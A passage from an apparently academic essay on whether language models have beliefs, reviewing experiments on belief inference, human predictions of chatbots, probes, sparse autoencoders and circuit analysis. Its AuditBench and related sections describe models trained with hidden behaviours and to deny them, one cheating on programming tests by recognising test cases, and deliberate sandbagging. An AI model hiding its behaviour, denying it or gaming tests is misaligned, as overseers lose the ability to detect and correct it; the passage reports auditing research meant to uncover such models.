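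For highly capable models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95 and R-squared was 60 to 90 per cent. Weaker models scored much lower. They tended to answer yes more often as z rose, but the relationship was weak and noisy. The strongest models came close to switching from no to yes at a fixed value of z.

The inferred number might mix belief with something else, such as caution about medical advice. Smolin and Wilder tried giving each case two numbers instead of one and, separately, replacing the formula for decisions with more complicated curves. Neither change noticeably improved the predictions.

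The procedure had already seen how each model answered every type of question, so it might simply have learned those habits. In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder used one α and one β for all the matched decisions and took the threshold τ from the wording of the question:

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τⱼ)]

They could then estimate α and β from, for example, bets and stated thresholds, and predict decisions on questions that described the costs of mistakes. They could also use two domains to predict the third, or change both the domain and the wording. For the most capable models, concordance on these decisions stayed close to 1 and R-squared was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. R-squared fell for predictions about Werewolf when they inferred z only from answers about likelihood. Predictions for weaker models became much less accurate.

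This bears on the Canberra example, which compared the belief hypothesis with a shorter rule about when the assistant says "Sydney". That rule covered only one question. For capable models, Smolin and Wilder's formula covers kinds of question, and even subjects, that it was not fitted to, so the belief hypothesis has the advantage. For a weak model, an interpreter may do as well with a separate rule for each kind of question.

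### Stated probabilities and decisions

An interpreter can often save effort by asking the model for a probability. For the best models, that one answer gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the available answers together, measured as improvement over chance. For instance, if all the answers together gave a concordance of 0.90, where chance is 0.50, the stated probability alone would give over 0.86.

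*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes another check on stated probabilities, which tests whether a model's actions are linked to the truth in a way that those probabilities don't account for. Suppose a model gives two patients the same probability of disease but tends to recommend screening only for the one who is actually ill. Its decisions then reflect information that its stated probabilities left out. Smolin and Wilder applied a similar check to z and estimated that, for highly capable models, little such information remained.

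A model may not follow instructions even when its beliefs are measured well. Smolin and Wilder compared the thresholds stated in the prompts with those the models used. The strongest model came closest to the stated thresholds, while weaker ones often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision in another form. A weak model might give an event a 60 per cent chance and still decline a bet on it at two to one. Smolin and Wilder argue that such a model may still have a degree of belief that affects all its decisions, though it doesn't work out a probability and apply the stated rule to it. They also note that risk aversion could explain the reluctance to bet.

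Developers may be able to train such inconsistencies away. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) train models to stick to the probabilities they have stated and to choose the action with the highest expected utility, regardless of how the problem is worded. An interpretationist would have no reason to discount a model's beliefs just because its coherence came from training.

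### The model and the instance

Smolin and Wilder put each question in a separate prompt, so their main results show that answers from different virtual instances fit a common degree of belief. To see whether an instance also has beliefs of its own, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases in each domain. Each model produced five pieces of reasoning per case and was asked for a probability five times after each piece, which gave 750 answers per model in each domain.

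Typically, about half of the variation in a model's answers to a case came from differences in the reasoning that preceded them. Two instances that read the same patient profile but reason differently may therefore end up with different degrees of belief. Smolin and Wilder also tried predicting an instance's answers from those of an instance that had reasoned differently about the same case. These predictions were useful, but usually worse than predictions from answers that followed the same reasoning.

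On this evidence, the model's instances share some beliefs and develop others during a conversation. A company that wants to know how its assistant generally answers can sample many conversations. Someone who wants to know what the assistant will do next in one conversation should use evidence from that conversation.

An agent's inclinations can change even within one piece of reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracked which of four moves (up, down, left or right) an agent favoured as it reasoned. The agent changed its preferred move six times on average before settling on one. Even when it gave a move a probability above 0.9, there was still about a 9 per cent chance that it would change again. An interpreter who stopped reading halfway could easily attribute the wrong intention to the agent.

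### What the results leave open

Smolin and Wilder's interpreter has an easier task than the tester in the Canberra example, because most of their decision questions state what the model should aim for. The tester had to work out what the assistant wanted as well as what it believed. None of Smolin and Wilder's 16 questions involves a user insisting on an answer. The tester could extend the method by inferring z from neutral questions and then checking whether z predicts what the assistant says under pressure.

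The procedure is also not a radical interpreter. It relies on the questions, which people wrote in English about kidney disease, to interpret "yes" as yes and the number as being about kidney disease. An interpreter who thought the model was instead describing what medical texts usually say about such patients could use the same z and make the same predictions.

The results bear on the hypothesis that models accept claims without believing them. Practical stakes can change what someone accepts, but a single value of z predicted a capable model's decisions even as the stated stakes varied from 2:1 to 19:1. We would expect this if the model had a stable degree of belief and took the stakes into account separately.

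Smolin and Wilder limit their claims to single decisions about yes-or-no questions, and say that other tasks still need testing. They accept that a sceptic could agree with every result and still deny that models have beliefs. They also warn against assuming that models form beliefs or respond to evidence as people do. An interpretationist who follows Dennett can count the results as direct evidence of belief, but a representationalist would want to know what inside the model corresponds to z.

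### How people generalise from one answer

Ordinary users have no such procedure. They usually see a few answers and guess what the model will do next. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied these guesses. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 examples across 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

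For most random pairs of questions, the answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other. BERT, a small language model trained on the survey data, could predict from the text of the questions which pairs would be exceptions. It also predicted that people were more likely to revise their estimates after a wrong answer (46 per cent) than after a right one (32 per cent). The difficulty of the task seems to matter too. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier findings that people think a system is less accurate after it makes a mistake on an "easy" task than after it makes one on a hard task.

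These habits are reasonable for judging people, but a model's abilities may not go together the way a person's do. Vafa and colleagues found that Llama-2 70B could calculate an economic quantity correctly and then fail at basic arithmetic. They also describe an imaginary model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who saw some of its successes might trust it with all of mathematics, and so get more errors than they would from a weaker model they used only for arithmetic.

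They then compared people's expectations with the answers of eight models. GPT-4 matched expectations best for users willing to rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong. For users who required 99 per cent confidence, it did worst, scoring 0.379 against 0.392 for the much smaller Alpaca. That gap is small, and Vafa and colleagues used BERT to estimate people's expectations instead of asking people about each model. Developers have since replaced all eight models, so the ranking is now of historical interest. Vafa and colleagues also note that people saw only one answer at a time and may generalise better as they get used to AI.

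More evidence does not always correct such expectations. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

### Predicting a model's choices

People can predict whether a model's answer will be correct partly by judging how hard the question is, but when a choice has no correct answer, their prediction depends more on what they believe about the model's preferences. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) had 300 people in the United States make nine economic choices and then predict what a chatbot would choose on behalf of a user. The chatbot was GPT-4o, but the participants didn't know that. They saw its instructions and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10 per cent of its average choice.

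| Decision | People's average choice | People's average prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to give away out of 100, if the recipient gets double | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 |
| Tokens to bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling them | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 |
| Whether to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% cooperate | 51% cooperate | 10% cooperate |

In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. He and colleagues scored this on a scale from 0, where the prediction matches the human average, to 1, where it matches the model's, and the scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20.

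Participants also expected the chatbot to share their preferences. In the first problem in the table, participants who gave away ten more tokens themselves predicted, on average, that the chatbot would give away about five more. The same tendency appeared in a tenth problem that participants had not faced themselves, so they weren't just repeating their earlier answers.

In a second experiment, 300 other people predicted the choices of human participants. They projected their own preferences to a similar extent but were considerably more accurate, probably because other people's preferences are similar to their own. In the problem where the recipient gets double, they predicted an average gift of 24.5 tokens, and the actual average was 20.7.

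The people predicting GPT-4o had seen none of its choices, so they relied on something like charity and assumed it would want roughly what they wanted. Under Lewis's version of charity, they should allow for the model's very different history, but few people know enough about a model's training to do that. Experience with AI tools didn't make predictions noticeably more accurate. He et al. tested people's predictions about one model, which had to answer without reasoning first. They think newer models may choose more as people predict, but they expect people to go on projecting their own preferences.

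### Whether explanations help

A user can also ask a model to explain an answer and use the explanation to predict the next one. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports an experiment in which 28 people saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related question, first without and then with its explanation of the first answer. With the explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, while their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

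The gain is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. But they sometimes misled people who had been right without them. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

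The benefit also depends on the task. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen et al., 2025) found that explanations helped users predict how a model would summarise news, but that there was much room for improvement when the model gave medical suggestions.

Language models can take the user's place as predictors. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five of them, from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, to predict the behavior of two other models. The two models' ordinary explanations did not improve the predictions. After researchers trained those two models to explain themselves, their explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate, because the explanations confidently described effects that often didn't occur.

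### What the public attributes to chatbots

People can predict a chatbot's answers without thinking that it has a mind. Researchers use surveys to ask directly whether people think it has one, and many of these surveys focus on consciousness. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* reports that in one survey, most US participants attributed at least some conscious experience to language models, and people more familiar with AI did so more often.

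This tells us little about belief, because people treat the two separately. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) distinguishes attributions of experience, such as emotions and consciousness, from attributions of intelligence, such as reasoning and planning. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes these as dimensions that researchers can separate in people's answers. Belief is closer to intelligence, but someone may think that a chatbot can reason without having any view about whether it believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

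The two kinds of attribution also respond to different features of a conversation. *AI models as consciousness attributors* reports an earlier finding that self-reflection and expressions of emotion make a model seem conscious more than apparent knowledge does. The same feature sometimes made a model seem more conscious to some respondents and less conscious to others. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that the way a company presents its product also affects these attributions.

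It is also unclear whether respondents mean what they say. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) notes that someone may say "ChatGPT is conscious" without believing it. People may also attribute consciousness indirectly, for example by saying that a chatbot cares. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* accepts that some of this talk is harmless fun or roleplay, but argues that a significant number of users may be sincere, since some have taken extreme actions after becoming attached to a chatbot.

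On most versions of interpretationism, these surveys are evidence about their respondents, not about chatbots. Mölder's version is an exception because it relies on ordinary people's attributions, but even he would need a survey about particular beliefs, answered by people who had seen how the chatbot behaved.

### Human and statistical interpreters

None of these studies compares people with the statistical procedure on the same task. Vafa and colleagues' participants predicted whether an answer would be correct, and He and colleagues' participants had no examples of the model's choices. Smolin and Wilder's procedure had hundreds of cases to learn from and several answers about the case being predicted. Its better results may therefore come more from its evidence than from its method.

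A person could probably predict a capable model nearly as well as the procedure does by asking the model for a probability and comparing it with the threshold in the instructions. If the model gives a probability of 12 per cent and its instructions are to screen at 10 per cent, it will probably recommend screening. A weak model is harder for a person to predict. If it gives an event a probability of 60 per cent, a person will expect it to accept a bet on that event at two to one. The procedure may correctly predict a refusal, because it uses the model's responses to other bets.

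More data about a case helps the procedure most when the model is weak, since a strong model's stated probability already contains most of the useful information the procedure can get from it. Whether more data helps people depends on the kind of data. An explanation may increase their confidence more than their accuracy, and a few successes may lead them to think the model has abilities it doesn't have. A record of how the same model answered similar questions would probably help them more.

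Background knowledge helps if it comes from similar subjects. The procedure predicts a capable model better in one domain after learning about the same model in two others. People's lifelong knowledge of other people helps them predict human choices, but it misled them when they predicted GPT-4o's.

The procedure's main weakness is that researchers must choose the questions in advance. Smolin and Wilder chose the events and wrote the 16 questions, whereas a person who notices an odd remark about Australia's parliament can ask the assistant what it meant, and may discover a belief that nobody had thought to test for. Smolin and Wilder also had to discard any case where the software couldn't read all of a model's answers, which removed 37 per cent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B.

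## Experiments with access to model internals

Smolin and Wilder's procedure predicted a model's answers from its other answers, without reading anything inside the network. Adding access to the network's internals has sometimes made interpreters worse at finding out how a model behaves, even though they should do at least as well with it, since they can ignore whatever doesn't help.

### An investigator with different tools

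*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared what an investigator discovers with and without access to a model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions defer to users who are wrong, much as the Canberra assistant does. Others give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, or are sceptical of AI regulation when someone brings up particular legislation. Some versions learned their behaviour from conversations that displayed it, and others from documents that described it. Every version was then trained not to admit to its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This produced 56 models, four for each behaviour.

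The investigator was also a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In all 13 set-ups it could chat with the model it was studying, and in 12 of them it had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. It studied each model 16 times in each set-up.

Five of the tools need internal access. Two steer the model, which means adding numbers to its activations to change its replies, for example to make them more honest. The logit lens shows which words the model would predict from a middle layer's activations. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features, which are patterns that often correspond to a recognisable topic. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations.

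Most of the other tools need only text, but they give more control over it than a chat window does. The investigator can write the start of the model's reply, have the model write the user's next message, or have it continue a piece of plain text. Each of these tools also came in a version in which a second language model writes many varied inputs and returns all the results at once.

| Tool, in addition to chat | Internal access | Success rate |
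|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | No | 53.2% |
| Finishing a reply the investigator began, with a helper | No | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Without the helper, the three text tools did no better than chat alone, even though they gave the investigator more control over the text. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the investigator never tried it.

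Whether internal access helped depended on the model under investigation. When the model had learned its behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against admitting it, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. With the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Steering towards honesty harmed the investigations throughout, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the investigator pursued them.

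### Finding evidence and understanding it

Internal access helped most with the sceptic about AI regulation. When the models had learned this behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against admitting it, the investigator identified it in only 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. With the sparse autoencoder, the investigator saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two text tools.

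No internal tool helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. The autoencoder, the logit lens and the oracle were all applied to activations from 50 general prompts, which may barely reflect a behaviour that appears only with certain users. Even with access to every activation, an interpreter still has to choose which prompts to run.

The investigator also missed behaviours when it had good evidence of them. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases. The autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became much more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The investigator read summaries of conversations that described this pattern, but concluded that the model was flattering the user. A person with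 the same summaries might have guessed better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect stronger AI investigators to use their tools better.

The summaries came from Petri, a program that holds long test conversations with a model. They helped most with the model that deferred to users, which the investigator identified in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and 17 without them. This tendency may not show until someone puts pressure on the model. The summaries made the investigator worse at spotting a strong concern for animal welfare, which it found in 37 runs with them and 60 without, because it relied on them and asked fewer questions of its own.

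### Weights and training data

None of the 13 set-ups gave the investigator the training data, so the results don't show how much the data would have helped an investigator who already had the weights. But the most successful tools recovered some of the data's content. Continuing plain text with a helper worked in over 80 per cent of runs on models that had learned from documents, probably because it led them to write text like those documents. When the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers had to write the user's next message, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, like those in its training conversations.

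Activations can also reveal what a model was trained on. In a study cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after further training, and identified the subject of that training more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. The comparison requires both versions of the model, which a developer has but an outsider often doesn't. The study is also a reason for caution about *AuditBench*, because narrow training of this sort leaves traces that are unusually easy to read. Behaviours that arise gradually in ordinary training may be harder to find by examining a model's internals.

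Sheshadri and colleagues describe an earlier game in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team judged which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests. It classified one model correctly using replies and activations, and two once it could also train the models. Calling all five honest would have been correct for three. One team and five models are too few to show how often such methods fail.

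### Knowledge a model doesn't express

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model, for example, gives advice that suits a woman but says it has no information about the user's gender. A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret using various tools. Text tools again worked best, especially starting the model's reply for it. Internal tools helped less, but consistently. In some of the clearest cases, activations strongly indicated a female user while the model was writing its denial.

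Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, looked for the same kind of hidden assumption in ordinary conversation. They gave 1,000 prompts from real users to a model that assumed its user was a woman and to the original model, then used two automatic methods to describe how the replies differed. Neither method found the assumption. Few of the prompts gave the model a chance to show it, and even then the model rarely did.

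This is like Byrne's walker who sees a rabbit and tells nobody. Kempf and colleagues think internal access could plausibly have revealed the assumption. But Cywiński and colleagues' guesser had an advantage besides access, because they told it that the model knew the user's gender and asked only which gender it was. An interpreter who doesn't know what she is looking for has a much harder task, however much of the model's internals she can read.

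### Looking for truth in activations

These studies searched for behaviours and secrets. To look for beliefs more directly, researchers often use a probe, a small program that learns to sort a network's activations into categories. Friedman and Duede explain the method with sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican". A researcher feeds the network many sentences, records the activations for each one, and labels them "true" or "false". The probe learns from the labelled activations without seeing the sentences. If it then correctly sorts the activations for new sentences, the activations contain information that correlates with whether a sentence is true.

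A feature that correlates with truth in one set of sentences may not do so in another. Friedman and Duede report that some early probes, trained only on affirmative sentences, failed on sentences containing "not", so they can't have been detecting truth in general. Later probes did better. One study found two directions in a network's activations, one that tracks truth in general and another that depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negative.

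A probe that handled negation perfectly could still be tracking something other than truth, such as whether experts widely believe the sentence. The researcher can add sentences whose truth differs from what experts believe, but only if she has thought of this alternative and knows the truth better than the experts do. Experiments with the board game Othello also show how much depends on the researcher's concepts. Some networks trained only on lists of moves appear to keep track of the board. Researchers get very different results when they look for "black" and "white" than when they look for "mine" and "yours". Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other, but a researcher who tried only "black" and "white" might wrongly conclude that the network wasn't tracking the board.

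On most accounts, sorting sentences correctly isn't enough for belief. Friedman and Duede discuss Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein's proposal that an internal state counts as a belief only if it is mostly accurate, fits with the network's other such states, works the same way across subjects, and helps produce the network's output. To test the last condition, the researcher has to alter the state, because it can contain information the network never uses.

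### Many explanations of one small network

A probe tests for one kind of information, while mechanistic interpretability has the more ambitious aim of working out the procedure a network uses to turn its input into its output. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one procedure meets the field's own standards. They used networks small enough for a computer to check an enormous number of candidates.

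The simplest networks that Méloux and colleagues studied compute XOR, or "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. One of these networks has two inputs, two layers of three neurons each, and one output. The researchers deleted parts of it in every possible combination and kept each remainder that still computed XOR perfectly, which is called a circuit. They then interpreted each neuron in the circuit by choosing a boundary and counting activations above it as 1 and those below as 0. They accepted an interpretation if every neuron then behaved like a logic gate, such as AND or OR, applied to the neurons before it.

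One circuit uses two neurons from each layer. We can interpret the first neuron as meaning "the inputs are not both 1" and the second as meaning "neither input is 1". The third and fourth neurons receive their signals from these two, and each has two possible boundaries.

| Inputs | XOR | Third neuron, lower boundary | Third neuron, higher boundary | Fourth neuron, lower boundary | Fourth neuron, higher boundary |
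|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With the lower boundaries, the third neuron means "the inputs match", so the output can be the reverse of the third neuron, and the fourth has no role. With the higher boundaries, the fourth neuron means "exactly one input is 1", so the output can be a copy of the fourth neuron, and the third has no role. Both procedures give the right answer for all four pairs of inputs. Méloux and colleagues list 24 acceptable interpretations of this circuit. They found 59 circuits in the network, with 114,230 interpretations in total.

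An intervention could help decide between the two procedures. Suppose we run the network on the inputs 0 and 1, but replace the fourth neuron's activation with the one it has when both inputs are 1. The output should change from 1 to 0 if it copies the fourth neuron, and stay at 1 if it depends only on the third neuron.

Méloux and colleagues' second method uses interventions of this sort. They start with a procedure, look for groups of neurons that might carry out each step, and swap those neurons' activations between runs. The procedure passes if it always predicts how the output changes. In another small XOR network, they tried two procedures and both passed, with 159 ways in all of matching their steps to neurons. Interventions therefore rule out some explanations but can still leave many.

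Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the two middle layers from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. The number fell when one network had to compute several functions at once, which may be encouraging for language models, since they do many things with the same weights. But nobody can list every circuit in a language model to check. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to language models, but say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger networks has to show why.

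### Features that depend on a random start

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers usually begin with features instead. A sparse autoencoder finds features by converting each set of activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilding the original activations from that list. Each position in the list is a feature. Researchers learn what a feature responds to by looking at the texts for which its number isn't zero.

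An autoencoder's weights start as random numbers, which training then adjusts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether the starting numbers matter. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same layer of a small language model. They used the same text in the same order and changed only the starting numbers.

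The features come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one autoencoder with one in the other to maximize the average similarity. They measured similarity on a scale where 1 means two features point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. They ran the algorithm twice, once on the weights that detect a feature and once on the weights that rebuild activations from it. They counted a feature as shared if both runs paired it with the same feature, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

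Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent. Training more autoencoders only slowly reduced the share of features found in just one of them. With nine autoencoders on the small model, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one still appeared in none of the others.

Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. So an engineer who finds no feature for Canberra in her autoencoder can't conclude that the model lacks the concept, because another random start might have produced that feature. The autoencoder's design also matters, since earlier studies of smaller ones with a different design found that over 90 per cent of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful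 way of dividing up a model's activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

### AI systems that interpret other models

Describing 131,000 features by hand would take a very long time, so researchers have language models do it. Paulo and Belrose scored each description by how well it separated 100 passages in which the feature was active from 100 in which it wasn't. Guessing would score about 0.5, and a perfect description would score 1. The average was 0.72, and a quarter of the descriptions scored below 0.62. A typical description is therefore partly right about when a feature is active, but leaves a lot out.

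When two autoencoders learned almost the same feature, the descriptions of it could also be almost the same. In one pair, the first description was "adverbs that express frequency" and the second was "adverbs indicating frequency". This is weak evidence that AI interpreters agree, because Paulo and Belrose chose examples with high scores and used the same method to write both descriptions.

Kempf and colleagues compared two methods of producing hypotheses about how two models differ, such as "this model gives more dangerous advice than that one". The first has a language model read pairs of replies and list the differences, then groups and summarises those differences. The second passes the replies through a separate language model with an autoencoder and looks for features that are more common in one model's replies. A language model then puts those features into words.

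A judge (another language model) scores each hypothesis by reading 500 new pairs of replies. One score is how often the behaviour appears, and the other is how often the hypothesis correctly identifies the model when it does. For a model that had learned to give risky financial advice, the hypothesis about harmful advice applied to 17 of the 500 pairs (3.4 per cent) and identified the model correctly in all 17.

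The two methods often detected the same difference but described it differently. When Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the first method reported that the newer version organises information in tables. The second reported that it uses more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that mark out a table. Both descriptions are true, and the second is a consequence of the first. Other differences were detected by only one method. For instance, only the first reported that the model with the risky financial advice wrote much shorter replies than the original, averaging about 68 tokens instead of 496.

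The judge is also an interpreter, and Kempf and colleagues warn that such judges can be unreliable. In *AuditBench*, the judge only had to compare the investigator's guesses with a behaviour the researchers had planted in the model. An ordinary model has no known answer to compare them with. Separately, an activation oracle's reply that "the model is thinking about Canberra" could come from what the oracle learned in its own training. One way to check such a reply is to use it to predict something and see whether the prediction comes true.

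### From many explanations to beliefs

All 24 interpretations of the XOR circuit give the same output for each pair of inputs. If somebody said, fancifully, that whenever the circuit outputs 1 it believes its inputs differ, they would say so on the same occasions whichever interpretation they preferred. Similarly, two engineers might trace the answer "Canberra" to different circuits and still agree that the assistant believes Canberra is the capital of Australia. The same belief can have more than one possible mechanism, just as Dennett's stockbroker can place the same order with many different movements.

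On the best-theory version of interpretationism, different explanations of a model would lead to different sets of beliefs only if they predicted different behavior or fitted the constraints on interpretation differently. Differences in predicted behavior are usually easy to test. If the explanations predict the same behavior, an interpretationist can leave the choice between them to engineers.

Representationalists have more to worry about, because they think a belief is an internal state with a particular content. In the XOR circuit, the third neuron means "the inputs match" with one boundary and "both inputs are 1" with the other. Unless something settles which boundary is right, there is no fact about what that neuron represents. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They doubt that preferring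 the simplest explanation is enough, since doing so didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. They also consider accepting any explanation that lets people predict and control the network.

### Whether to look inside at all

*Interaction, not Dissection* argues that researchers should stop trying to map a model's internal states and assign a meaning to each. It recommends using the same methods for experiments, in which researchers change something inside the model and study how it then behaves. On this view, internal access is still useful as a way to get informative responses. The regulation case in *AuditBench* fits this description fairly well, since the features only suggested a topic and the investigator found the behaviour by asking about that topic.

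Warwick Business School's *How can you trust AI*, by Nick Chater and Simon Myers, compares AI systems with people, who come to understand one another without inspecting brains. People question each other, change the assumptions and check for consistency. Chater and Myers would treat AI systems the same way, but they admit that a system could pass every such check and still be deceiving its users. Partly for that reason, they think internal analysis still matters for safety.

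*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) claims that years of work have produced no insight into how AI systems behave. That is too strong, because internal tools helped to expose the sceptic about regulation and the hidden assumption about gender. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) argues that safety requires understanding how a system works as a whole, and that researchers need mechanistic interpretability to gain that understanding. The results so far don't show that it can provide this for a language model, and in both studies that compared tools directly, the best text tools did better than the internal ones.

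*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Many single features aren't reproducible, because they don't reappear from a different random start. A claim about what a model believes could meet all three criteria even if the features that first suggested it did not.

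### The Canberra assistant's weights

Suppose an engineer has the weights of the Canberra assistant, and a probe classifies "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as false while the assistant is agreeing with it.

She can alter the state that the probe detects and repeat the tester's questions about the parliament and the ambassador. If those answers change along with the answer about the capital, the state functions much like a belief about the capital. If only the word "Canberra" becomes less likely, she has probably found something narrower, such as a tendency to produce that word.

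A second engineer using a different autoencoder may describe the state differently. If the two engineers expect the assistant to write different cities on the government official's form, they can test their predictions. If they make the same prediction about this and every other case they can think of, their remaining disagreement is about how the network works.

Neither engineer has yet shown what the assistant wants. Activations from a single plain question may contain no sign of a wish to please, just as the general prompts in *AuditBench* may have contained little sign of a preference for Anthropic's researchers. To find such a wish, the engineers would have to record the assistant's activations while a user insists that the answer is Sydney, and compare them with activations from conversations where the user insists on a true answer.

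## A language model as interpreter of itself

The engineers recorded the assistant's activations to find out whether it wanted to please its users. With a person, they would probably have asked first, because of a presumption called first-person authority. *Introduction to Knowing Our Own Minds* (2000) contrasts a person's thoughts with her height or date of birth, which she has to find out the same way anyone else does. When she says what she thinks or hopes, other people usually treat her as knowing best, simply because the opinion is her own.

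### Davidson on first-person authority

Davidson tries to explain this presumption in "First Person Authority" (1984). It applies to what a speaker says about her own present beliefs, desires and intentions, but not to what she says about her past ones or about other people's. She can still be wrong, since people deceive themselves and others sometimes have the evidence to prove it. But even then, Davidson thinks, she keeps a special claim to be right about her own beliefs, whereas an eyewitness can lose credibility by being short-sighted or prejudiced.

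In Davidson's example, he says "Wagner died happy" to a listener. He supposes they both know that he holds this sentence true and that he understands it, so as to avoid assuming what he wants to explain. Davidson then knows what he believes, but the listener may not, because she can know that he understands the sentence without understanding it herself.

This leaves the question of why we should presume that speakers know what their own words mean. A listener works out a speaker's meaning from clues, such as his other remarks, his education and the objects around him, and she may get it wrong. The speaker doesn't interpret himself like this. If someone asks him what his sentence means, the best he can do is say that "Wagner died happy" is true if and only if Wagner died happy. When the listener says the same about his sentence, she assumes that he uses those words as she does.

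Davidson also imagines two people with no common language who have to learn to communicate. One of them consistently applies sounds to things they can both see. Nobody else uses this "language", so he can't be misusing it. A sound means "rabbit" because he regularly applies it to rabbits. The listener may find no pattern in his sounds, and then there is nothing to interpret. But if she can interpret them, he usually means what he thinks he means.

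A speaker can still be wrong about a word's dictionary meaning. In *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs*, Davidson quotes a television character who says "We need a few laughs to break up the monogamy". Listeners easily realise that he means "monotony". Davidson adds that a speaker can't intend to mean something by his words unless he expects his audience to understand them that way.

### Inner observation and Wright's account

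An older explanation is that people know their own minds by looking inward. Davidson objects that this only raises the question of why we should see better when we inspect our own minds than when we inspect other people's. Gilbert Ryle denied that there was any special authority to explain. He thought we learn about ourselves the same way we learn about others, and are just better placed to do it. A man's conversation surprises his wife less than it did when they were engaged, because she has heard more of it. On Ryle's view, the tester in the Canberra example should have more authority about the assistant than the assistant does, since the tester has read a thousand replies and the assistant can see only one conversation.

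Richard Rorty suggested that people might have earned their authority about their own minds. In his story, they first described their minds using the same kind of evidence they used for others. They then found that they could do this without evidence, and that the resulting descriptions explained their behaviour better, so they agreed to treat those descriptions as privileged. Davidson replies that this doesn't show that the two kinds of description are about the same states. But Rorty's story does suggest testing whether language models' self-descriptions help anyone predict them. In Hong and Roth's experiment, the explanations barely helped people do so.

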